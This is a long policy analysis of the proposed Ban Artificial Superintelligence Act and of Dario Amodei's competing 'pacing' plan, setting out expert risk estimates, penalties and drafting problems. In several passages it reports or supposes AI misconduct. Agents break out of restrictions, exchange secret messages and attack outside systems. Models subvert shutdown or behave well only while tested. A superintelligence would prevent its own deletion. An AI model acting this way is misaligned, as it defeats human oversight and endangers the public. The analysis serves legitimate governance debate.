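The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reports. Meeting those conditions could take a long time. Homeland Security, the last Cabinet department that Congress created, took in most of its agencies a little over three months after President George W. Bush signed the law in November 2002, but those agencies already had staff and regulations. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire scarce specialists, many of whom earn far more at the companies they would be regulating. Federal agencies also commonly need a year or more to write a major rule, and companies could then sue to block it.

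The president could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. The Senate would have similar influence if it had to confirm the department's leaders. The sponsors call the pause temporary, but its length would depend partly on these political choices, so companies could not plan around it.

The sponsors say they are holding companies to their own promises. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office noted that Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The office said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. The comparison is only partly fair, because the companies promised to stop if their own safeguards fell short and kept the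 right to judge whether that had happened. The Act would take that judgment away from them and halt every project above the threshold, even if the company's safeguards were good.

Casar told reporters that the Act would not pause all AI, and he mentioned the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. Because the pause applies to development, companies could presumably keep selling advanced models they had already finished, unless those models had a precursor trait.

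### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports. Because each system would need its own approval, the department could reject a new model from a company that already had a charter.

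American banking works similarly. A federal office has granted charters to national banks since the 1860s, and it sends examiners to inspect them. The analogy supports the sponsors' argument that charters are compatible with a large and profitable private industry. It is weaker on safety testing, because the science of testing AI systems is young, while bank examiners can draw on long experience of how banks fail. The department would have to set standards before there was agreement on what makes a model safe.

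An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice, but the department would make the decisions. The board would help with the shortage of knowledge, though most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them or recently did.

The department would monitor the most capable systems at every stage, including training. Approval at release would come too late to prevent some accidents, because a model can escape from a test or help design its successor before then. According to the September summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.

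Engineers cannot delete a model's ability to hack, because that skill is spread across billions of settings and overlaps with useful ones. Developers can train a model not to use a skill, though further training can undo this, or they can keep certain material out of its training data. A department that required complete removal might therefore be asking for something nobody knows how to do, while accepting a model's refusals as removal would mean relying on a fairly weak safeguard.

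If a company built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction. This would require deleting every copy of the weights, which is easy if they have stayed in one secure data center. If someone has published or stolen them, the department can destroy only the copies it finds. Destruction could also come too late for the kind of system Sanders has in mind, since a machine that can defeat any attempt to stop it would presumably prevent its own deletion. Destruction is a plausible remedy for a system that meets the legal definition but is still under control, though that is also the kind of system its owners would fight hardest to keep.

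The Act would also make it United States policy to seek an end to superintelligence worldwide. The September summary mentions international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, and Roll Call reports that the department would have to work with the State Department on agreements. The ban and the pause would not depend on other countries agreeing. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to this. The ban would be permanent, which even some people who want strict regulation, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, object to.

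### Prison and dissolution

Anyone who broke the prohibitions, or tried to get around them, could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum that Cappelletti says would apply in some cases. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means a court could order them to shut down, according to Ganglani.

These are severe penalties for a technology law. Ganglani compares them with the European Union's AI Act, which caps fines at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but its engineers and executives cannot treat prison that way. If they believed superintelligence might be worth trillions of dollars, almost any fine might fail to deter them.

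Dissolution may be too severe to be a credible threat. It would be a serious threat to a company that only builds AI, such as Anthropic. But Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which also runs Google Search and Gmail. A court would be very reluctant to dissolve a company like that over the conduct of one laboratory, and the company would know it. Withdrawing the AI charter would be a more practical punishment, since it would end the company's AI business without closing its other businesses.

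The sponsors justify the prison terms by comparing them to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The federal penalty for making an atomic weapon without authority is harsher, at least 25 years in prison, but it applies only to people who "knowingly" take part. Under the Act, recklessness is enough for a criminal penalty, according to Schlangen's article in Reason. In American criminal law, people are generally considered reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway.

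That standard could cover a lot of ordinary AI research, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A researcher who starts a large training run knows that the result may be better at hacking or AI research than the last model. If it is, a prosecutor could argue that the researcher knew of the risk and ignored it. If the law punished only intentional violations, however, a company could avoid testing its models for the listed traits and then truthfully say that it never meant to build a model that had them. A recklessness standard closes that loophole and is familiar from manslaughter law. But it works better when people can tell what they must not risk, and the list of traits gives them poor guidance.

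### Whether the ban would reach AI already in use

Relying largely on the sponsors' own words, Schlangen argues in Reason that the Act would outlaw AI systems that people use today. The Act prohibits any system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In their press release of 23 September, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", which is another trait the Act lists. If both statements are true, the systems that frontier developers have already built are illegal under the Act on two grounds.

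In early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen concedes that people could debate whether a doubling means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that the Act does not qualify "automate" in this way.

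The effect of AI alone may be smaller than the doubling. If the earlier pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then the pace without AI would have been between 1 and 1.5. AI therefore raised the pace by between a third and 100 percent. Most people would call a doubling a great acceleration. It is much less clear that an increase of a third would qualify, although a company would certainly notice finishing a year's work in nine months.

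METR's estimate also measures something slightly different from the trait in the Act. It describes progress at one company, where many people used several AI systems and a growing supply of chips, while the trait concerns what a single system can do. AI is best at research tasks that have clear instructions and a result someone can check. Deciding which questions to pursue is harder to measure. The estimate is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up research at a leading developer, but weaker evidence that any one model can automate the whole process.

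The main dispute is whether "automate" means automating the whole process or any part of it. If any part is enough, the clause is absurdly broad. It would cover Ganglani's example of automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries different training settings and keeps the best. Engineers have used these programs for years, and few people, if any, think they threaten humanity. A court would look for a narrower meaning, especially in a criminal law, because the Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair warning of what they forbid.

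The Act's wording allows a narrower reading. It describes a precursor trait as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a judge could hold that a system has a listed trait only when it has enough of it to make superintelligence a real possibility. Searching for good settings or lying in a game of poker would not count. The rest of the Act supports this reading. Courts try to interpret a law so that every part has some use, and the sponsors evidently expect companies to keep building advanced AI under charters after the pause. If every capable model were illegal because it could deceive someone or help with research, the department would have almost nothing to charter.

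The narrow reading would exempt most chatbots, but it is less likely to exempt the most capable models. An AI system that does much of the work of designing its successor is a plausible step toward superintelligence under any reading, and the sponsors have said in a press release that such systems exist. That statement would not bind a court, but a prosecutor would quote it. Schlangen is probably right that the Act would cover some AI already in use, though he has not shown that it would cover most of it.

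Sanders and Casar could reply that this is what they intend. They proposed the Act because they think companies have already built systems they cannot control, and the September summary assigns the department to oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests the sponsors expected to find some. A company might then keep its models on the market by making them worse at hacking and AI research while leaving them able to summarize documents or help a doctor with a diagnosis. The ban would work like a product recall. That position is coherent, but the sponsors have presented the Act mainly as a way to stop a future machine, and voters who like that idea may feel differently about losing part of a product they use every day. The recall would also depend on removal methods that do not yet work reliably.

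Better drafting could fix much of this. The Act could specify how much of the research process a system must be able to carry out without human direction, or let the department set a test for each trait and make it a crime to release a system that fails. It could reserve prison for people who knowingly break the rules or deliberately avoid testing. Casar has since spoken of a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement, but when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to the Act. Schlangen found that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

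## The case for a pause and a ban

Better drafting could narrow the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but any version would forbid companies to build something that several of them openly aim for. Sanders's reasons come down to four claims:

- Leading experts, including people who build AI, say that it could end humanity.
- The companies that build it admit that they neither fully understand nor fully control it.
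- Governments stop other dangerous products until their makers can show that they are safe.
- Being wrong about the danger would cost far more than a delay.

He concludes that Congress should pause advanced AI now and rule out superintelligence for good.

### How the argument works

Even someone who thinks there is a 95 percent chance that all will go well can accept the argument, because no regulator would license a reactor with a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone in the nearest town, let alone everyone alive. If well-informed people disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, that is a reason to find out before going further, and a pause would give them time to do so. Yoshua Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Bengio (2023) had earlier told the Senate Judiciary Committee, "We cannot afford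 to wait until a crisis".

Sanders also argues from consent. In a September post that Axios quotes, he objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". On this view, even a small risk is the public's business, because a company that risks everyone's life is choosing for people who never agreed to it. This is a good point, but it supports letting voters and their representatives decide, and they might decide to take the risk.

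All of this supports a pause better than a permanent ban. To justify the ban, Sanders would also have to argue that no amount of research could make superintelligence safe enough, or that people should not want it even if it were safe. In the same post, he described superintelligence as an artificial mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Hardly anyone would object to banning a machine that is uncontrollable by definition, but the Act defines superintelligence mainly by what it can do, so it would also ban a superintelligence that people had learned to control.

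The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, makes the fullest case that people cannot yet control it. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development. MIRI argues that today's training methods shape a system's behavior without letting engineers choose its goals. A system far more capable than people would probably pursue goals nobody intended and would have good reason to stop anyone from interfering. If MIRI is right, safety tests do not help much, because a system that understood it was being tested could behave well until it no longer had to. Because the argument is about current methods, someone who accepted all of it could favor a ban that lasts until researchers find better ones.

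### What the experts said

Curi names the people Sanders quoted but does not include the quotes. The table lists each person's position on his remedies and a prominent statement they made about the danger, though this may not be the statement Sanders quoted.

| Who | Claim | Date | Ban, pause or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years | December 2024 | Ban, until it is safe and the public agrees |
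| Yoshua Bengio | The risk of extinction should be a global priority | May 2023 | Pause in 2023; since 2025 the same conditional ban as Hinton |
| Dario Amodei | 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilization | October 2023 | Neither; favors pacing |
| Elon Musk | AI is "far more dangerous than nukes" | March 2018 | Six-month pause in 2023; no ban |
| Alexandr Wang | Hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained self-improvement | November 2026 | Neither, in the post containing the claim |
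| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon | September 2026 | A halt to some research; no permanent ban |
| "More than 1,000 scientists" | Governments need the means to pace automated AI research | July 2026 | Neither |

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. He gave his estimate of 10 to 20 percent on BBC radio, and it came up again when Sanders brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol, according to a transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology. The estimate is a personal judgment, not a calculation. Hinton's Nobel speech was perhaps more accurate about the state of knowledge: "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." A campaign handout called *AI Safety Briefing* quotes that line, along with the remarks by Musk and Amodei in the table.

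Bengio and Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including top executives from three of the leading AI companies. The statement gives no probability and proposes no law, which made it easy for people with very different politics to sign. The two scientists have since become more specific. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid self-improvement, and in urging governments to act.

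Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 percent, which he gave on a podcast, includes catastrophes that people might cause by misusing AI or going to war over it, as well as those in which the AI itself goes wrong. His estimate for the event Sanders fears most, human extinction through loss of control, would therefore be lower. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei writes of his own concerns that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

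Musk made his remark at a festival in Texas, where he also called the lack of regulation insane. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) includes him among the technology leaders at odds with President Trump, who has resisted their calls for more government oversight.

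Wang makes two claims in his post, and the second is closer to Sanders's position. The first concerns "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, so he may believe that the right constraints would work. But Giella also quotes him as finding it "equally hard to imagine" people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and he attached no such condition to this second claim. He wrote the post while helping to run Meta's effort to build superintelligence.

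Christiano gives Sanders his most useful support because he has worked on AI risk for years, at OpenAI and in the US government. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His main reason was that AI may soon automate AI research, which he thought could take anywhere from several months to several years. He expected that most people could die if humans lost control of a superintelligence, as Chivers (2026) also reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

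In November, Christiano gave three estimates of the danger, which press accounts made sound more alike than they are. He gave about a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover within the next year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His 20 percent estimate covered a wider set of outcomes in which AI stops people from living normally, including collateral damage. His "coin flip" applied only if companies took the most reckless course and built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opens by calling a coin toss perhaps the best odds available.

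The phrase "more than 1,000 scientists" matches its source less closely. Curi's article links it to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which AI company employees asked for the ability to slow AI down when necessary. They are a different group from the 1,000 or more experts Sanders cited in the spring, who did call for a pause in 2023.

Sanders selected the people he cites, so his list shows that serious people believe the danger is real, but not how many of their colleagues agree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear that AI will cause human extinction.

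### Experts who reject the remedy

Of the six people Sanders named, only Hinton and Bengio have called for anything like his ban, and theirs is conditional. The other four matter to his argument because of what they believe about the danger. Someone can be right about a danger without being an authority on how to regulate it, so Sanders can accept Amodei's assessment while preferring a different policy. He would be misleading the Senate only if he implied that all six supported his bill.

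Whether a pause would make people safer is also a factual question, and some of these experts have thought about it carefully, so their reluctance still matters. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent but does not want a general pause may expect a pause to fail or make matters worse. Sanders needs to answer that objection, and quoting more warnings about extinction does not address it.

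Amodei, Musk and Wang would lose money and influence if Congress stopped their work, so their opposition to a ban is weaker evidence than their admission that the work is dangerous. Hinton and Bengio have much less to lose, and both have moved toward supporting a ban. In 2023 Hinton declined to sign the letter asking for a pause because he thought China would continue if America stopped. By October 2025 he was calling for a ban on superintelligence.

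Christiano falls in between. In November he said of the companies' work on better AI algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", according to Constantin. That is close to part of the pause, but his broader program is coordination among companies, slower development when necessary and common safety standards, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). Wilkins thinks his position undermines his warnings, and asks why someone who believed them would not be "ripping the wires out of the walls". Christiano answers that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that he joined its board to help. He may overestimate a director's influence, but his warnings about AI could still be right. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* disagreed about whether the appointment had softened his language.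 If it had, his private view would be closer to Sanders's than his public statements are.

Axios mentions a more cynical objection, that talk of doom is advertising because it makes the product sound powerful. That is a fair reason to discount what executives say, particularly when they are raising money. But the objection does not explain why Hinton gave up a job at Google or why Bengio, a university professor, has spent years on the subject.

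Sanders offers a proposal as well as a warning. In September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by 2030. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about it. The Act's sponsors also reject Amodei's alternative as too weak. Casar responded, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and safety experts warned that Amodei's plan would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

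### What the companies admit

In his August letter to the heads of three AI companies, published by his Senate office, Bernie Sanders called AI a technology that nobody can "fully understand, predict or control". Few AI researchers would dispute this, but the objection is that the same is true of many useful things. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand general anesthesia.

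Medicine can manage without complete understanding because researchers can test a drug on many people, measure the results and expect the next pill to be the same as the last. But each new AI model is different from the one before, and the abilities that matter most are the ones nobody has seen yet. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it is being observed. So not knowing how AI works is more dangerous than not knowing how a pill works, although good testing could make up for some of that ignorance.

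Sanders claims a greater loss of control than the companies have acknowledged. He said in September that their leaders "publicly acknowledge" that AI "is escaping their control", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged particular incidents in which their models broke out of restrictions and hacked other companies. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) retells the most dramatic incident, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and exchanged secret messages. A company that acknowledges such an incident admits that its safeguards failed, which is serious, but not that it can no longer switch its models off. To argue from these incidents to a risk of extinction, Sanders has to rely on the experts' prediction that future systems will be much harder to stop.

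### Toys, restaurants and research

Sanders's examples were a toy and a restaurant that had already hurt someone, but he could have made a stronger case by citing the rules that apply before anyone is hurt. Since 2008, American law has required toy makers to have an accredited laboratory test their products before sale, and a restaurant generally needs a health permit before it opens. Casar's complaint that AI is less regulated than a food truck relies on rules of this kind. They support what Sanders wants from the pause, which is for companies to prove their products safe first.

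The comparison is also weak because toy and restaurant rules protect customers, so they mostly apply when a product reaches the public. A toy maker can build whatever it likes in its own workshop, but the Act would stop work inside the laboratory, before there are any customers to protect. Sanders can reply that an advanced model may be dangerous even in the laboratory, since it could escape or begin to improve itself before anyone sells it. The right comparison would then be dangerous research, such as some work in biology.

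In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. Scientists largely complied. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for each level of risk, and the work resumed. Within a few years it led to bacteria that make human insulin. The researchers had stopped because of a possible danger that had not harmed anyone, and the delay did little damage.

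This is a much better precedent for Sanders than the toy, but only for a pause. The biologists also had advantages that Congress would lack. They were a small community, they stopped voluntarily, and they could physically contain a microbe with methods they already understood. Nobody has an equivalent method for containing a superintelligence. Supporters of a ban see that as a reason to stop, while opponents fear that a pause with such a demanding condition would never end.

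The nearest parallels to a permanent ban are weapons treaties. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop germ weapons and has no expiry date. But superintelligence might cure diseases, while germ weapons have no valuable peaceful use. The parallel is persuasive to people who think a bad outcome is nearly certain, as MIRI does, but much less so to anyone who thinks the technology could turn out well or badly.

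### The price of being safe

"I would rather be safe than sorry" is a claim about costs, and some rough arithmetic helps to test it. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 62 million deaths a year, which is a generous assumption, and that a pause delays this by two years. The delay would cost about 12.4 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people alive. The pause saves more lives than it costs if

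reduction in the chance of extinction > 12.4 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.15 percent

So a pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 670. That reduction is very small compared with Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Someone who thinks Hinton's figure is ten times too high could still favor a pause if it removed a fair share of the remaining risk.

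That proviso is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because the case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which the size of the risk doesn't settle. If researchers used the two years to learn how to control AI, the reduction could be large. If everyone started again afterwards with the same methods, it would be close to zero. A pause could even increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead. People who say "better safe than sorry" usually assume that waiting is the safe choice, which is disputed here.

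Justifying a permanent ban requires a much higher estimate of the danger than justifying a pause does, or much more weight on future generations. Under the same assumptions, a ban would lead to 620 million additional deaths over a century, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. Supporters can respond that companies could keep developing AI below the level of superintelligence, which might provide most of the medical benefits anyway. They can also object that the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later, whose lives extinction would prevent. Counting those people makes the required reduction in risk far smaller, although people disagree about how much weight future generations should have.

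Sanders's argument needs his appeal to experts. Without it, "safe than sorry" would let anyone who can imagine a catastrophe demand that work stop until someone rules it out. The same reasoning would have applied to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without doing so. That was a good reason to go ahead, and nearly every expert accepted it. AI has no comparable reassurance, and some of the people who know it best are among the most worried.

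### Support from the laboratories and the right

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Act when Sanders and Casar introduced it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune. He objects to the gamble even if the odds are decent. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks "an existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely result of the current path. He supported the ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future", whereas the Act would make it permanent.

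These are a few of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, so they do not represent opinion there. But they have publicly asked Congress to outlaw a goal their employers are pursuing, and it is hard to see what they gain by it.

Many more people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The signers, who include Hinton and Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *AI Safety Briefing* counts more than 136,000 signatures, but anyone could sign online, so the total reflects the campaign's reach more than expert opinion.

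The Act has neither of those conditions. Research could eventually end the ban the Statement calls for, with the public having a say in when, but the Act would keep superintelligence illegal even if every expert agreed that it was safe, unless Congress changed the law. Sanders could add both conditions to the version he introduces in 2027. That would align the bill with the Statement, which Hinton and Bengio signed, and address the complaint that he wants to forbid even a superintelligence that people could control. But companies would then have a strong incentive to announce a consensus early, and someone would have to judge whether it was real.

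The Statement's signers also include Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist and now an influential broadcaster on the populist right. In September 2026 Bannon and Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington. Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) places them at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Both had already opposed data centers, and both accuse rich technology executives of making decisions that belong to ordinary people, a complaint closer to Sanders's point about consent than to estimates of extinction risk.

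Bannon spoke at the same conference as Sanders, but he may not support the Act, which would create a new Cabinet department with power over an entire industry. In 2017 he named the "deconstruction of the administrative state" as one of the Trump administration's main aims. The populist right would find a simple ban easier to accept than the pause, which ends only when the new department is operating.

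## The case for slowing AI without a general ban

Dario Amodei, one of the experts Sanders cited in his speech, had published his own plan for Congress two days earlier. He shares much of Sanders's worry and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but he opposes a general pause. People in the industry call his approach pacing, which means slowing AI development through tests, waiting periods and oversight. Pacing has far more support inside AI companies than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does, and critics of pacing see that support as a point against it.

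### From the July letter to the September call

The term comes from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They believe the world "lacks" these tools today (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes the request as preparation for future coordination.

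Chief executives and chief scientists signed along with ordinary staff. The software developer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories and names Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, aims to build superintelligence, which the Act would forbid.

They turned to the government because they think no company or country can slow AI down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a problem in game theory. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind, so they all keep going. The companies could make a deal among themselves, but competitors who agree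 to limit output risk breaking antitrust law.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and called for an immediate slowdown. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

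Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to the call, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Axios reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed it. Their support is significant because they run Anthropic's main competitors, but it did not commit any of them to a particular delay.

### Amodei's plan for Congress

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five parts, the first three of which are about finding out what AI companies are doing. Each company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or began using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.

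An outside tester who receives a finished model cannot tell whether the company has already used it to design the next one, but someone with an employee's access could check.

The government could then block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. This would fill a gap in current law, because no statute clearly lets a president stop a company from training a model.

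The fourth part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI has helped build AI for years, for example by writing code that filters training data, and he sees no reason to forbid that. But he considers AI that builds its successor without human involvement or understanding too dangerous for any company to attempt. To keep companies from reaching that point, he proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to make future models more capable. A federal agency could extend the wait substantially.

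Suppose a company finished such a model on 1 March. Under a 90-day rule, its engineers would have to keep using the previous model for their research until 30 May. They could presumably use the new one for safety work right away, since the rule restricts only capabilities work. The rule would need a clear test for "significantly greater" capabilities, or a company could avoid the wait by dividing one big improvement into several small ones.

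Amodei suggests two methods for the fifth part, pacing itself. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until their safeguards catch up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about the second, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggests that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a halt is warranted.

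A limit on computing power gives companies no such reward, but like the Act's threshold, it is easier to enforce than a judgment about safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, prefers the limit for now but still thinks the government should have the power to block models. He expects the government's decisions to be contested, but trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

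### Why Amodei opposes a general pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, including treatments for major diseases. He also believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Amodei differs most from Sanders on the last belief. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Good choices could make the risk "very small". If he is right, a halt is useful only if companies spend the time improving their methods.

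This also explains why he supports a slowdown now but thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them could have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compares it to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

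That is a good answer to the worry that a pause would waste time, but Sanders could use it too, since researchers could study today's models during a general pause without training stronger ones. Amodei's argument for slowing down therefore does little to show that stopping for a year would be worse. To show that, he has to rely on the drawbacks of delay and on competition from authoritarian states.

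In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts that careful work can make AI safe enough but doesn't really argue for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards mostly work on today's systems. The dispute is over whether they will work on a system much smarter than its makers, and managing current models well is weak evidence that they will.

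### What Anthropic did itself

Amodei announced Anthropic's own slowdown in the November essay. For its next generation of models, the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work had not progressed enough by January.

Some reports confused this with a separate decision about releases. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model, but they apply to a model the company has not begun to train. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch dangerous requests, and had restricted its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

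Anthropic used the time to move staff from capability work to safety and security. Dozens of technical employees had already moved, and more than 100 others were following, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic will observe a waiting period too, but only for 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen the period, which Lotz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The short wait is consistent with his argument that the whole industry needs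 a rule, because a company acting alone takes on all the disadvantages of waiting.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, since the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier and its price had been unsteady, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do much harm.

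### Marcus's conditional alternative

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed the Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and says it "certainly" needs an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023. He objects to a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI, which he thinks is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He also considers the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and too focused on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

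Marcus suggests that the sponsors borrow wording from Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute. Under that wording, companies could keep building specialized tools and systems well below the current frontier. They could build more capable and autonomous systems only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that people could control them. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a high standard to work toward, whereas only Congress could lift the Act's ban.

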